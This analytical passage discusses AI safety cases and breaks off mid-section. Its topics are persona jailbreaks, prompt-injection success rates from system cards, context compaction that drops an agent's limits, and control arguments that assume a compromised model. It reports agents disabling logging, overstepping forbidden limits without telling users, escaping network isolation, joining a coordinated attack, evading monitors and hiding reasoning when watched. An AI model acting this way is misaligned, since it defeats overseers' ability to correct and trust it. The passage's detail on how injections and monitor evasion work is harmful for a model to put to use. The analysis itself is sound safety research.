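Suppose an employee tells a coding agent to play a character who rejects oversight, and the agent turns off logging. Some people would say the agent's deference to people was shallow. They would argue that if one paragraph of instructions can remove its acceptance of oversight, then training attached that acceptance to a single character, and anything else that changes the character could remove it too. On this view, persona jailbreaks are evidence about alignment, and resistance to them is a reason for the developer to trust a model.

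Others would say that the agent was obeying its user. Training taught it both to follow instructions and to accept oversight, and when the two conflicted, it followed the instructions. An actor who plays a murderer tells us very little about whether he would kill someone. The developer still has a problem because the logging is off, but it has learned how the agent prioritizes conflicting instructions, not what the agent would do unasked.

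The insecure-code experiments give the obedience reading some support, since bad behavior spreads when a model produces it unasked but not when someone has requested it. An odd result from Marks and colleagues also gives it some support. When they supplied the start of a thought about a secret goal, Claude Opus 4 continued it with a plan to make paperclips, a common goal of dangerous AIs in takeover stories. They find it extremely implausible that training encouraged this goal. More likely, the model was continuing the text as a familiar fictional character would.

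But following instructions can't explain everything, because models can also produce a harmful character's words when nobody has told them to. Llama encouraged suicidal thoughts unprompted, and OpenAI made GPT-4o misaligned by changing its activations, without asking it to misbehave. On the other hand, Lu and colleagues' capped version of Qwen still agreed to play the insider-trading broker but refused to help or suggested ethical alternatives. A model can apparently take on a role without taking on its values, so agreeing to play a part is weak evidence that the model has adopted them.

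Young (2025) explains in *Information-theoretic Distinctions Between Deception and Confusion* why behavior alone often can't settle such questions. Young compares an agent whose actual goal has drifted from the intended one with an agent that hides its goal while people are watching. In the first case, the intended and actual goals have little mutual information, so knowing one tells you little about the other. In the second, the agent's behavior reveals less about its goal when someone is observing. An evaluator sees only observed behavior, which can be the same in both cases.

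Young applies this to jailbreaks. A successful jailbreak might mean that the model's safety goal is brittle and that a goal such as following instructions easily overrides it. Or the prompt might have changed the model's beliefs about whether anyone was watching. The first explanation fits both sides of the dispute over role-play, so a test would have to separate what the user wants from what the character wants.

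Researchers could give an agent a persona opposed to oversight and assign it ordinary work, with instructions that don't mention logging. The user would later end the role-play explicitly and ask for an honest account. In other runs, researchers would induce the same persona by steering the agent's activations instead of requesting it. They would also run the agent with no persona to measure how often it misbehaves anyway.

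| Condition | If the agent is obeying its user | If its deference is shallow |
|---|---|---|
| The user assigns the persona but never mentions logging | It mostly confines itself to what the user seems to want | It often disables logging or finds other ways to avoid oversight |
| The user ends the role-play and asks what happened | It stops, restores the logging and tells the truth | It sometimes continues or lies |
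| Steering produces the character without a request | It interferes with oversight much less often | It interferes about as often as when someone asks |

The last two conditions are the most informative because the agent's behavior can't be explained as obeying a user's request to play a part. In one, the agent keeps deceiving a user who has plainly ended the game, and in the other, nobody asked it to play a part. The first condition is easier to dispute, because a user who asks for a rebel might reasonably expect some rebellion.

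The test would have to look real to the agent, or the agent might treat it as fiction. Steering can also make a model incoherent, so researchers would need to check that the steered agent could still do its ordinary coding work. Otherwise, a low rate of interference could mean only that the agent was too confused to do anything complicated. Results might well differ between models, and if they did, a developer could not rely on another company's. If its own agent stopped and told the truth every time, resistance to requested personas would be weak evidence of its alignment, and the developer would have more reason to test for drift.

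## How prompt injection can turn an agent against its operator

Unlike an employee who asks a coding agent to play a rebel, someone who plants a prompt injection is an outsider the agent isn't supposed to take instructions from. The agent may follow the injection anyway, while still acting as the ordinary assistant, because it mistakes the planted text for part of its job. An injection can therefore do as much damage as a hostile persona.

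### From planted text to action

An agent's orders and the material it is working on both reach the model as text, so the model has to tell them apart. An outsider who can write a web page, an email or a software library's documentation that the agent reads can exploit a mistake.

The agent then acts with its own permissions. The outsider who edits the library's documentation has no account at the AI company and cannot start a computing job or change a logging setting there. The coding agent can do both because the company gave it that access for its normal work. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes injections as especially dangerous when an agent can both read private data and act on the user's behalf.

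Neither the user, who asked for a bug fix, nor the developer wants the result. The outsider who wrote the injection may not have targeted either of them, since one passage on a public page can compromise any agent that reads it.

An agent hijacked by prompt injection looks to its operator like a disloyal employee. Both have valid credentials and can hide a harmful act among legitimate work. The comparison is weaker on motive. An agent that mistakes planted text for an order is more like a clerk who pays a forged invoice, because it has no secret aim to protect and may well report what it did. It becomes more like the disloyal employee if the text also persuades it to act as a character with different values. An instruction hierarchy should help with mistaken orders, while a stable character matters more for resisting the change in persona.

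### How often injections succeed

Developers publish a system card with each major model, describing its abilities and safety tests. Anthropic and OpenAI both report results in their system cards on a benchmark from Gray Swan, a security company. The benchmark uses planted texts that participants in a competition wrote to make an agent leak private data, destroy data, compromise a system or make an unintended payment. The agents were writing code, operating a computer or using other tools.

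Anthropic used 1,130 of these attacks. A single attempt against Opus 5 succeeded 0.2 percent of the time, and an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded at least once 2.0 percent of the time. The corresponding rates were 0.5 and 5.5 percent for the older Claude Opus 4.8, and 3.1 and 20.0 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic ran its own models without added safeguards and other companies' models through their public services, which may include safeguards.

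OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports an attack success rate of 8.5 percent over 15 attempts for a version of Astra with safeguards enabled, compared with 27.0 percent for Sol. Astra's 8.5 percent is not directly comparable with Opus 5's 2.0 percent, because OpenAI used a different set of 1,810 attacks, on which Sol did worse than on the set used for Opus 5. Astra's rate is about a third of Sol's on OpenAI's set, and Opus 5's is a tenth of Sol's on the other set. Opus 5 is probably more resistant than Astra, but the size of the gap is uncertain.

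In tests with OpenAI's automated attacker, the share of indirect injections that failed rose from 96.23 to 99.79 percent with Astra. OpenAI also trains its models against this kind of attacker, so part of the gain may come from familiarity with it.

Anthropic warns that a fixed set of known attacks can give a false sense of security, so it also runs tests in which the attacker adapts. The coding test used an automated attacker that had practised on earlier models. In the computer-use test, the automated attacker refined its attacks directly on the test cases. The browser test used attacks by professional testers, in environments that were not part of the models' training. The table gives results for models using extended reasoning.

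| Test | Model | Successful attempts, without and with safeguards | Scenarios with at least one success, without and with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding (40 scenarios, 200 attempts each) | Claude Opus 4.8 | 7.03%; 2.09% | 23; 15 |
| | Claude Mythos 5 | 0.45%; 0.41% | 8; 11 |
| | Claude Opus 5 | 0.56%; 0.18% | 13; 4 |
| Computer use (14 scenarios, 200 attempts each) | Claude Opus 4.8 | 7.14%; 5.11% | 7; 8 |
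| | Claude Mythos 5 | 0.82%; 0.46% | 4; 3 |
| | Claude Opus 5 | 0.54%; 0.25% | 1; 1 |
| Browser (129 scenarios, 10 attempts each) | Claude Opus 4.8 | 31.5%; 0.08% | 81; 1 |
| | Claude Mythos 5 | 29.7%; 0% | 71; 0 |
| | Claude Opus 5 | 3.70%; 0% | 11; 0 |

Repeated attempts help the attacker more in some scenarios than in others. In the coding test, fewer than one attempt in 100 succeeded against Opus 5 without safeguards, yet the attacker succeeded at least once in 13 of the 40 scenarios. If every attempt had had the same chance, the attacker would have succeeded at least once in about 27 scenarios, so the successes must have been clustered. They were even more concentrated in the computer-use test, where all of the roughly 15 successes in 2,800 attempts came from one scenario. About 7.5 percent of attempts succeeded in that scenario and none did in the other 13, so the average rate of 0.54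 percent does not describe any individual scenario.

Anthropic calls these tests deliberately permissive because a real attacker usually doesn't know the details of the target system and risks detection with each attempt. That reasoning is fair for someone attacking one company. But an injection in a popular software library is tried again whenever an agent reads it, even if its author never revises it.

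Resistance to prompt injection has improved quickly. VentureBeat reported that when Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, operated a graphical interface without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8 percent of the time. The chance that at least one of 200 attempts succeeded was 78.6 percent, or 57.1 percent with safeguards. Those last two percentages match 11 and 8 out of 14 scenarios, so this was probably an earlier run of the computer-use test in which Opus 5 failed in only one scenario.

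But resistance to injection has not improved steadily from model to model. VentureBeat's *Anthropic’s browser agent got hijacked 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged* reports that Claude Mythos Preview, without safeguards, was hijacked in the browser 5.9 percent of the time. The later Mythos 5 was hijacked 29.7 percent of the time. Both sets of results give 31.5 percent for Opus 4.8, which suggests that the test had not changed. A developer can't assume that its next model will resist injection as well as the last one did.

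A model that resists planted text may still comply with a malicious user. According to Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5 (September 2026), the model did at least as well as Opus 5 on every injection test the company reports. But when tested as a coding and computer-use agent without production safeguards, it had the lowest refusal rate for malicious requests of the models compared. The coding agent could therefore become harder for an outsider to manipulate by editing documentation, but more likely to comply when an employee asks it to turn off logging.

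The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* is based on a browser test in which no attack succeeded in any of 129 scenarios. Attacks could still succeed in up to about 3 percent of similar scenarios. The result is also for Opus 5 with Anthropic's strongest safeguards, which check both what the agent reads and what it tries to do. Without them, the model failed in 11 scenarios. A developer that credits the model's own resistance in a safety case should use the figures without safeguards and attribute the rest of the improvement to the safeguards.

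### Whether the tests cover oversight

Most of the harms in these tests are ones that a thief or vandal would want. Neither card's injection results include a separate figure for planted text that tells an agent to disable its monitoring, lie to its overseers or ignore a shutdown request, though turning off logging might count as compromising a system. A low rate of data theft is only indirect evidence about those actions. An agent trained to be suspicious of any instruction in a document should resist all such instructions about equally, but one trained mainly on examples of theft may be less wary of text that presents a logging change as routine maintenance.

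OpenAI tests whether its agents respect oversight, but these tests don't use planted text. In one test, a second model blocks an agent's command as unsafe. At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around the refusal in 5 percent of runs, while Astra never did. In another, the barrier is part of the working environment, such as a message denying access. Sol looked for a way around it in 64 percent of runs and Astra in 19 percent. OpenAI built both tests after it finished training Astra, so the model could not have been trained on them.

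OpenAI's card reports these results in its alignment chapter and the injection results in its robustness chapter. A combined test would measure whether planted text can get an agent to ignore a refusal it would otherwise respect. Astra did well on each part separately, which is some reason for optimism about the combination but doesn't replace testing it.

OpenAI found that Astra could sometimes evade its internal monitors when authorized testers asked it to carry out certain sabotage tasks. If an agent can do this, the developer depends more on it ignoring the same instruction from someone without authority, unless other control measures would stop the sabotage.

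### From one agent to many

Planted text affects every session that reads it, which already weakens Anthropic's argument that context-dependent misalignment stays contained. Agents can also pass the text on through memory, shared files and messages. If the coding agent copies a planted passage into the project's notes, the next agent to open those notes reads it too. Other agents then have more reason to trust the passage, because it appears in the team's own files rather than on a stranger's web page.

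If each hijacked session leaves the text where *n* other sessions will read it, and each of those follows it with probability *p*, then each hijacking causes *np* more on average. This would become serious if *np* were greater than 1, because the number of hijackings would keep growing. At Opus 5's rate of 0.56 percent in the coding test, that would take about 180 readers per hijacked session, or about 560 at the 0.18 percent rate with safeguards.

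Those numbers probably overstate the protection, because the test rates average over many different attempts, most of which fail. A passage that has already hijacked one agent is more likely than an average attempt to work on other copies of the same model, since they have identical weights. At the 7.5 percent rate from Opus 5's one weak computer-use scenario, 14 readers would be enough.

Developers have published little direct evidence about this. Anthropic had another of its models, Mythos 5, review a draft of the alignment assessment for Opus 5. According to the review, the assessment's automated audit had covered settings with several agents only thinly, and preliminary measurements showed that Opus 5 could pass on claims from the agents working under it without checking them. Anthropic found the review broadly reasonable and plans to analyze such settings. Repeating an unverified claim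 is less serious than obeying a planted order, but the same lack of checking would help planted text spread.

The Hugging Face incident of July 2026 suggests that agents can also influence one another through channels nobody set up for the purpose. METR's August investigation found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated OpenAI agents had exchanged messages and files, and about 700 had joined the attack.

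### When an agent loses its limits

An agent's context can also go wrong by losing information. When a long session contains more text than the model can handle, the software around the model replaces earlier material with a summary. This is called compaction. *The Missing Boundary*, a September 2026 study from Tencent's Zhuque Lab, examined what happens when the summary keeps the task but omits the limits on it.

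The researchers ran 1,800 simulated sessions with five models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and DeepSeek V4 Flash, on ordinary jobs in 16 fields. There was no attacker, and the agent always had a permitted way to finish. In one job, the operator asked for a plan to undo a failed software release. The agent was not allowed to carry out the plan, and if a check failed, it had to wait for the person in charge of the release. After the check failed, the agent changed the live system if the summary mentioned the goal and the available fix but not the prohibition, while the same model asked for permission if the prohibition was included.

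In the first 1,200 sessions, the researchers independently varied whether the job was urgent, whether the summary dropped the limits, and whether a forbidden action was available. When the forbidden action was available, agents took it in 55 percent of sessions if the summary dropped the limits and in 9.33 percent if it kept them. Urgency made much less difference, raising the overall rate from 14.5 to 17.7 percent.

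The researchers then tested agents in ten new fields, giving them urgent jobs in which a forbidden action was always available. Agents overstepped in 62 percent of 250 sessions without the limits and in none of 250 with them. To test whether compaction itself caused the failures, the researchers compared kinds of summary in four fields where failures had been common. Agents had no failures in 100 sessions when the summary kept the limits, but failed in 87 percent of sessions when it left them out.

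These rates don't measure how often agents fail in practice, because the researchers removed the limits on purpose. *The Missing Boundary* also defines loss of control broadly enough to cover any unauthorized action with an outside effect, including deleting a few emails. In most of these cases, people could still have corrected the agent or shut it down.

Restoring the limits may not always work as well as it did in the ten new fields, since agents in the first part of the study sometimes crossed limits they could still see. Anthropic describes a similar case from its internal use of Opus 5, in which a nearly finished version of the model fetched a web page by a method its instructions had forbidden. In its reasoning, the model mentioned the rule but argued that it did not apply, and it did not tell the user.

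Telling agents the rules still seems to help. Exame's *A Anthropic tentou fazer o Claude quebrar as regras* (2026) reports on Siren, an Anthropic test in which agents do routine tasks in deliberately weakened environments. Agents given explicit rules made fewer attempts to go beyond the permitted environment. Newer models also did better, perhaps because of their training. Mythos 5 misused outside resources in 25.8 percent of the scenarios, while the newest models did so in 0.6 to 1.6 percent.

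Agents also overstep in real work. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes Claude submitting a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have, and working around restrictions to reach data. Anthropic says the cases it has found so far had minimal real-world impact.

A compaction failure is much like a prompt injection. In both, the agent can keep its ordinary assistant persona, use its legitimate permissions, and do harm because its context no longer reflects what its operator wants. It may also sound normal throughout. In *The Missing Boundary*, the agents' status messages stayed confident and on task, so a monitor looking for hostile intentions could have missed the problem.

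When compaction removes a rule, the agent still has its operator's goal. For example, a coding agent that has lost the rule against changing the logging might turn logging off because it slows down a job. An injection supplies an attacker's goal, and the attacker can choose the most damaging action. Attackers can also adapt to a defense, whereas a developer can test for compaction failures ahead of time and make sure that summaries keep the limits. Keeping the limits would help against an injection only if the agent gives them priority over the planted text. *The Missing Boundary* didn't test this, because none of its sessions included a malicious instruction.

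Trained habits still mattered after the limits had disappeared. Across the ten new fields, failure rates ranged from 30 percent for Tencent's hy4-preview to 92 percent for minimax-m2.7. In a content-moderation job with the same incomplete summary, hy4-preview asked for approval before suspending any accounts, while DeepSeek's model suspended them without asking. This gives a developer some reason to value a cautious agent in a loss-of-control safety case, although even the most cautious of the five failed in nearly a third of its sessions.

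### Security flaw, misuse or loss of control

Many people who work on prompt injection treat it as a security flaw. A system that follows instructions in any document it opens has a vulnerability, whatever those instructions are, and the usual response is to fix what one can and limit the damage from the rest. The Decoder describes injection this way and notes that OpenAI conceded in December that it may never be fully solved. Exame reports that Anthropic, in its documentation for managed agents, similarly states that the model's behavior is not a security control and advises customers to restrict an agent's network access to the destinations it needs. On this view, a developer should measure resistance to injection but shouldn't base a loss-of-control argument on it.

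Injection can also count as misuse by a third party, which rightly puts the blame on the attacker. But developers' usual safeguards against misuse, such as refusing harmful requests and checking who has access, do little when the user is innocent.

The case for treating prompt injection as a route to loss of control rests on defining loss of control by its result, whatever the cause, as OpenAI does. The outsider who planted the injection may not control the agent any more than the company does, because they often have no further contact with the agents that read it. If one of those agents misinterprets the text or carries on longer than intended, the outsider may be unable to stop it.

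The companies' documents don't settle the matter. OpenAI reports injection results under robustness, next to jailbreaks, but also says its alignment training teaches Astra to recognize and resist injections. In its August *Risk Report*, Anthropic argues that known or context-dependent misalignment is less likely to cause a catastrophe through customers' use of its models than through its own internal use. Customers' agents probably read more text from strangers, but internal agents have access to more dangerous things. An internal coding agent that reads outside documentation while working on the company's next model has both problems.

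It seems most sensible to classify an injection by what the planted text could get the agent to do. Text that can only make an agent leak a customer list is a security problem, and a developer can leave it out of a loss-of-control safety case. If planted text could get the agent to disable monitoring, copy model weights or interfere with the training of a successor, the safety case has to address it, even if the company's security team fixes it. Otherwise a developer could report excellent injection results without finding out whether text planted in a library's documentation can get the agent to turn off logging.

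## The argument for assuming a compromised model and relying on control measures

A developer that cannot rule out that planted text or a new persona would turn its coding agent hostile can instead assume that the agent may already be hostile. The argument for doing this has three premises:

1. No developer can currently show that a model will behave well on every input it might receive.
2. A single assumption, that the model may act against its developer, covers every way this could happen. These include scheming (secretly pursuing its own goals while appearing to cooperate), a substituted persona, a prompt injection and poisoned training data.
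3. A developer can test its safeguards by telling a model to defeat them, so the result does not depend on reading the model's intentions.

Therefore, resistance to persona jailbreaks should bear no weight in a loss-of-control safety case.

An early statement of this reasoning appears in three sketches of safety-case components that Anthropic published in 2024. They imagine a developer whose model might be able to cause a catastrophe and also to undermine the tests meant to catch it. Anthropic said that the sketches were hypothetical and that none of them fully succeeded. The sketch about control measures uses this identity:

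P(misaligned and catastrophe) = P(misaligned) × P(catastrophe | misaligned)

The last term is the probability of a catastrophe if the model is misaligned. Anthropic says the most intuitive approach may be to show that P(misaligned) is small. The developer in the control sketch makes no claim about P(misaligned) and argues instead that P(catastrophe | misaligned) is small. Because no probability is greater than 1, an upper bound on P(catastrophe | misaligned) is also an upper bound on the whole product, even if the model is certain to be misaligned. Resistance to persona jailbreaks can lower only P(misaligned), so a developer with a low enough bound on P(catastrophe | misaligned) doesn't need it.

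The safety case also requires that the safeguards pass their tests, which the three premises do not state. If a developer assumed the agent was hostile and found that the safeguards would not stop it, the assessment would be honest, but the developer could not make a safety case.

### No test covers every input

The first premise is hard to dispute. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes the company's limited internal use of a model trained for long-running tasks. The model failed in new ways that OpenAI's pre-deployment tests had missed, and the company paused access while it built new tests and safeguards. Someone deliberately looking for failures would presumably find more.

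But a safety case doesn't have to cover every input. An aircraft manufacturer shows that dangerous failures are rare enough, not that no part can ever fail. A standard that excludes robustness because it can't be shown for every input would also exclude control, since a developer can't show that its control measures would defeat every possible strategy.

A defender of the argument could reply that control measures are easier to check than jailbreak resistance, because a company can list the systems its coding agent can reach and remove its access to some of them, but can't list every text the agent might read. This seems right for access limits but is less convincing for monitoring, because monitors have to recognize harmful behavior in every form the agent might produce.

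In *Giving AIs safe motivations*, Carlsmith (2025) separates controlling an AI's motivations from controlling its options. He calls an input dangerous if it puts the AI in a situation where it could really succeed in going rogue. If the coding agent has no access to anything important in a session, a persona jailbreak may make it hostile, but the input isn't dangerous in this sense. So the developer needs good behavior only on dangerous inputs, and every access limit reduces their number. The developer would still have to show that good behavior on safe inputs carries over to dangerous ones, which is hard to test because a failure on a dangerous input could do real damage.

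### One assumption for every cause

A developer who assumes the model is hostile doesn't have to classify persona failures as misuse or misalignment. The assumption also covers causes that character tests could easily miss, such as poisoned training data that makes a model misbehave only in one unusual situation.

However, these causes don't all produce the same opponent. A developer could assume that some runs of the model are compromised, that any given run may be compromised, or that all copies are compromised and cooperate with each other.

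| Assumption | What the developer can still rely on | What would make it plausible |
|---|---|---|
| Some runs are compromised | Most copies of the model, and any session it knows to be unaffected | One employee's request, or drift in a rare kind of session |
| Any given run may be compromised | Most copies of the model, but no particular session | Requests and planted texts that the developer doesn't know about |
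| Every copy is compromised, and the copies cooperate | No copy of the model, including any that monitors the others | A hostile goal that training has put into the weights |

Persona attacks make it plausible that some runs are compromised. The developer usually can't tell which ones, so it should accept that any given run may be compromised.

The assumption that every copy of the model is compromised is much harder to justify from persona attacks. An employee who asks for a hostile character changes one session. A passage in a popular software library could change many sessions in the same way, but it would have to reach every copy and succeed every time. The hostile agents would also need some way to work together. Scheming and poisoned training data are better reasons to worry about all copies, because the copies share their weights. Even then, the bad behavior might appear only in some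 contexts.

The Hugging Face incident showed that hundreds of agents can cooperate on an attack, although many agents did not join it. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, Christiano (2026) argues that the incident followed almost the same course as an attempted AI takeover would. The main differences, in his view, were that the agents did not see humans as obstacles to overcome and had no ambition to take over completely. Christiano, a safety researcher on the OpenAI Foundation's board, was speaking for himself.

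A persona opposed to human oversight might supply both. That is speculation, and the persona would have to last long enough and spread to enough agents to matter. Lu and colleagues found that ordinary requests tend to bring the assistant persona back, which is a reason to doubt that it would.

The cause also matters when a developer designs its tests. In Anthropic's sketches, testers challenge the safeguards with models they have deliberately made hostile, but they must plausibly explain how such a model could arise, because otherwise the test might be unrealistically hard. Anthropic admits that this rule is open to interpretation and that the details could favor either the testers or the safeguards. A developer therefore needs some view about causes to choose a realistic hostile model, even if its final argument doesn't mention causes.

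### Testing safeguards without reading intentions

A test of persona resistance is convincing only if the model would behave the same way outside the test. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*, reports that researchers testing OpenAI's Astra found that around half the time it could tell it was in a test. When they told it that someone was reading its written reasoning, it wrote much less. Good behavior and harmless-looking reasoning are therefore weaker evidence about Astra than a developer would like. Testers who tell a model to attack the safeguards avoid part of this problem, because they aren't treating its good behavior as evidence.

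Tests of control measures need the model to try as hard as it can. If a scheming model deliberately performed badly, the safeguards would look stronger than they were, so the model's intentions still matter. Anthropic calls getting a model's best effort in such a test "an especially challenging" problem. Ordinary refusals can also distort the result, so in Anthropic's sketches the developer reads through failed attempts to check that the model was trying.

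This difficulty is smaller for persona attacks than for scheming. A coding agent that is cooperative until someone changes its character has no reason to underperform deliberately in tests before then. If it refuses to play the attacker, the testers can see the refusal and try again. The third premise may therefore be more plausible for substituted personas than for the strategically deceptive model that Anthropic had in mind.

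Persona attacks raise a different problem because the hostile model may have human help. The employee who asks the coding agent to become a rebel may know which of the company's systems matter most and what its staff would consider normal. A model working alone would have to find these things out, so tests of a lone model may underestimate the risk. This conclusion rests on argument rather than measurement. The underestimate is probably small for simple access limits and larger for safeguards that depend on someone noticing unusual behavior.

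A developer could respond by including people in its tests or by arguing separately that the people with access are trustworthy. In one version of Anthropic's control sketch, which roughly follows the second approach, the developer offers the model only to vetted customers, trains them to stay within approved uses, and cuts off those who break the terms. Vetting would not help against an outsider who plants text, because that person doesn't need an account.

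### Monitors that read the same text

Suppose a second language model monitors the coding agent and reads the same library documentation to judge whether the agent's changes make sense. The planted text reaches both models and might affect both, so the developer can't multiply their separate failure rates to find the chance that both fail.

In Anthropic's control sketch, the developer treats the chance of sabotage by its monitors as negligible, either because the monitors are too weak for strategic deception to be a serious concern or because an analysis of their training suggests that it did not encourage deception. Neither reason gives much assurance that the monitors would resist instructions an outsider plants in the text they read. A model too weak to plot against its developer can still mistake such instructions for genuine ones, and it may be easier to fool than a stronger model.

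The analysis of training comes from another sketch, about personas. Anthropic suggests that a model first learns a mixture of many personas, and that later training might give more weight to the malign ones. The developer in this sketch checks whether its training rewards deception and finds, in the imagined experiment, that deception becomes less common. This could support a claim about the character a monitor normally has, but it doesn't rule out a new input bringing out one of the other personas.

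Anthropic accepts that some deception might remain, and notes that a model that is deceptive 1 percent of the time could change an evaluation's results by at most 1 percent, which might be acceptable. That reasoning works for the ordinary inputs used to measure the rate, but an attacker who found a passage that reliably brought out the deceptive persona could make it appear in the few cases that mattered.

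No experiment on this exact situation supports the objection, so a developer shouldn't assume that monitors usually fail along with the agents they watch. The developer should test the monitors with the texts that have already jailbroken the agent. The safety case would then count the monitors' resistance, even if it doesn't count the agent's.

### Whether the safeguards hold

An instruction to stop is useful only if something makes the agent stop. Li, Feng and Sun (2026), in *Position*, argue that AI safety needs alignment and also controllability, which means that people can reliably halt, override, redirect or constrain a system while it runs. Their benchmark, ControlBench, has 900 high-risk tasks in six categories. Each task gives an agent an objective and a limit or other control condition, and the agent fails if it continues toward the restricted outcome.

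They tested an agent based on OpenAI's GPT-5.2, first without extra safeguards and then with each of two add-ons from the public software that such agents use.

| Tasks | No added safeguard | SafeSkills | AutoSkills |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tasks | 63% | 58% | 59% |
| Gathering information about internal systems | 93% | 90% | 91% |
| Keeping unauthorized access to a system | 75% | 71% | 72% |

The percentages are failure rates. In many failures, the agent acknowledged the restriction or added a warning but still made progress toward the forbidden objective. Li and colleagues conclude that agents often treat a control signal as a conversational preference rather than a binding instruction.

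The rates probably overstate how often an ordinary agent ignores its limits. Li and colleagues generated candidate tasks partly with jailbreak techniques, including role-play, so their benchmark measures a mixture of disobedience and susceptibility to jailbreaks. GPT-5.2 is also no longer one of OpenAI's most capable models.

Even so, the results are a problem for both sides of the dispute. They support the view that a developer shouldn't rely on an aligned agent to respect its limits. But a control argument needs limits that hold when the agent doesn't cooperate, and the added safeguards often didn't hold. At best, they prevented only about 45 failures in 900 tasks.

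OpenAI's recent incidents give some evidence about stronger measures. On September 20, 2026, a model in training got past its network restrictions and reached the live internet. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. Containment had failed, but monitoring let people investigate while the run was still going.

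OpenAI also replayed its records of the Hugging Face incident through the expanded monitoring system. The system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their isolated environment and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. This is encouraging, but OpenAI expanded its monitoring after the incident and knew what had happened, so an unfamiliar attack would be a harder test.

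IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a report on a Chinese technology site, adds that OpenAI can now stop a research job's further output within 35 seconds of being ordered to. Most of the delay in September therefore came before anyone could have given that order. Although eighteen minutes is a fast response to an attack that takes a day, it is slow for a coding agent that can turn off logging in a few seconds, unless the developer can show that nothing irreversible would happen in that time.

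More capable models could defeat measures that work today. Christiano expects that AI agents may soon be better than the best humans at almost everything and think much faster, and he argues that shutting them down would be harder than it sounds. A developer would have to retest its safeguards with each stronger model, and might eventually find that they no longer work. But this doesn't make persona resistance a good substitute, because evidence of good character may become less reliable too. Christiano says that models penalized for cheating sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly.

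### Where a developer has control, and what it costs

Control measures are easiest to apply to a developer's own systems. The developer decides what its internal coding agent can access, keeps the records and can stop the work. It has less control over a customer's agent, which might use tools the developer has never seen. Anthropic notes in its sketches that people can't inspect suspicious sessions if the company has promised its customers privacy. It suggests that this may be tolerable because the threats that most need such inspection arise mainly inside the company.

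OpenAI's published rules only partly follow this division. The *Frontier Governance Framework* applies to models that OpenAI has deployed externally. It covers internal models only in some cases, for risks that result from circumventing oversight. The company's September guidelines on safety cases cover reinforcement learning but not internal or external deployment, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways*. A coding agent that employees use every day could therefore fall outside the guidelines and be covered by the framework only in some cases.

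IT之家 reports that OpenAI's employees can give an internal model access to more of the internet, the company's messages, its code and its infrastructure. This access gives the model more opportunities to do damage, so it is harder to argue that control measures would be enough if the model were compromised.

Treating every run as potentially hostile also takes a lot of resources. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports an estimate that the expanded monitoring adds 20 percent to the computing power used to run the monitored models. The stricter security requirements also took substantial engineering work and delayed research, and in August a significant number of jobs were still waiting for secure environments. After the September breach, OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days.

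Anthropic expected drawbacks like these. Its control sketch works only if the developer limits where people use the model, which could reduce revenue or prevent very beneficial uses. The developer might also have to delay a release because its monitoring wasn't accurate enough, even with essentially no concrete evidence that the model was a threat. The delay would be hard to defend within the company if competitors hadn't waited.

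The expense of control measures gives developers a reason to use whatever evidence they have, including persona resistance, when deciding where to focus their effort. It doesn't make that evidence any better. For example, a company could monitor an easily jailbroken agent more closely while still requiring a basic level of containment for every agent. It would need to make sure this basic level was enough for the agents it had judged robust.

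### How OpenAI combines alignment with control

OpenAI's September 2026 guidelines combine alignment training, containment and monitoring. According to the Indian Express, the company's first line of defense is to avoid rewarding bad behavior in training. OpenAI also says developers should track whether models recognize tests, improve the environments that contain models, and keep records that nobody can alter. It describes these guidelines as initial and expects them to change.

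Some of the guidelines protect against a careless reviewer or an absent responder. *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* (杨, 2026) reports that several senior managers should review the safety documentation for a training run, and each should be able to veto it. If nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time, the affected run should pause automatically. These rules don't establish that containment and monitoring would be enough if alignment training had failed.

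OpenAI's November account of how it manages risk comes closer to answering that question. At each stage, OpenAI judges whether its combined layers of protection are sufficient for the model's capabilities and access. This standard is less demanding than assuming the model is compromised. The layers might be sufficient only because a well-aligned model rarely attempts anything harmful, in which case the safety argument would fail if someone replaced the model's character.

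OpenAI uses a stricter test for containment, in which teams of its strongest models try to escape their restrictions, so a good result doesn't depend on the models being well behaved. A developer could apply the same standard to the whole safety case by requiring containment and monitoring to keep the risk acceptable even if the agent is hostile. Mowshowitz writes in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* that the September guidelines would be far ahead of current practice if OpenAI fully implemented them, but he isn't sure they would be enough.

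The three premises support a rule like that more strongly than they support giving persona resistance no weight at all. If the safeguards are sufficient on their own, persona resistance is unnecessary, but it can still show that the total risk is lower than the safeguards alone would suggest. The difficulty comes when the safeguards fall short and the developer wants to use the model's good character to make up the difference. The developer would then need to know how much less often the agent turns hostile as a result, including when someone is trying to make it hostile.

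OpenAI's arrangements with outside evaluators also combine both kinds of evidence. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, from Mowshowitz's newsletter, quotes four claims that Apollo Research, an AI evaluation organization, will assess at the company:

- Training did not give models an incentive to subvert oversight.
- Strong evaluations and red-teaming do not bring out subversion.
- Models have not attempted subversion during internal use.
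- The reasoning behind subversion would be detectable.

Resistance to persona jailbreaks could count toward the claim about red-teaming if the testers try to change the model's character. Only the claim about detectability would still help once a model had turned hostile. That claim may also be the hardest to support, because Astra wrote down less of its reasoning when researchers told it that someone was reading.

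## How much credit robustness evidence can earn, with a worked calculation

To count a coding agent's resistance to persona jailbreaks in a safety case, a developer has to estimate how much less often the agent turns hostile because of it. The best-developed estimates of this kind come from misuse safety cases, which depend on how hard it is to get dangerous help from a model.

### The evidence in a misuse case

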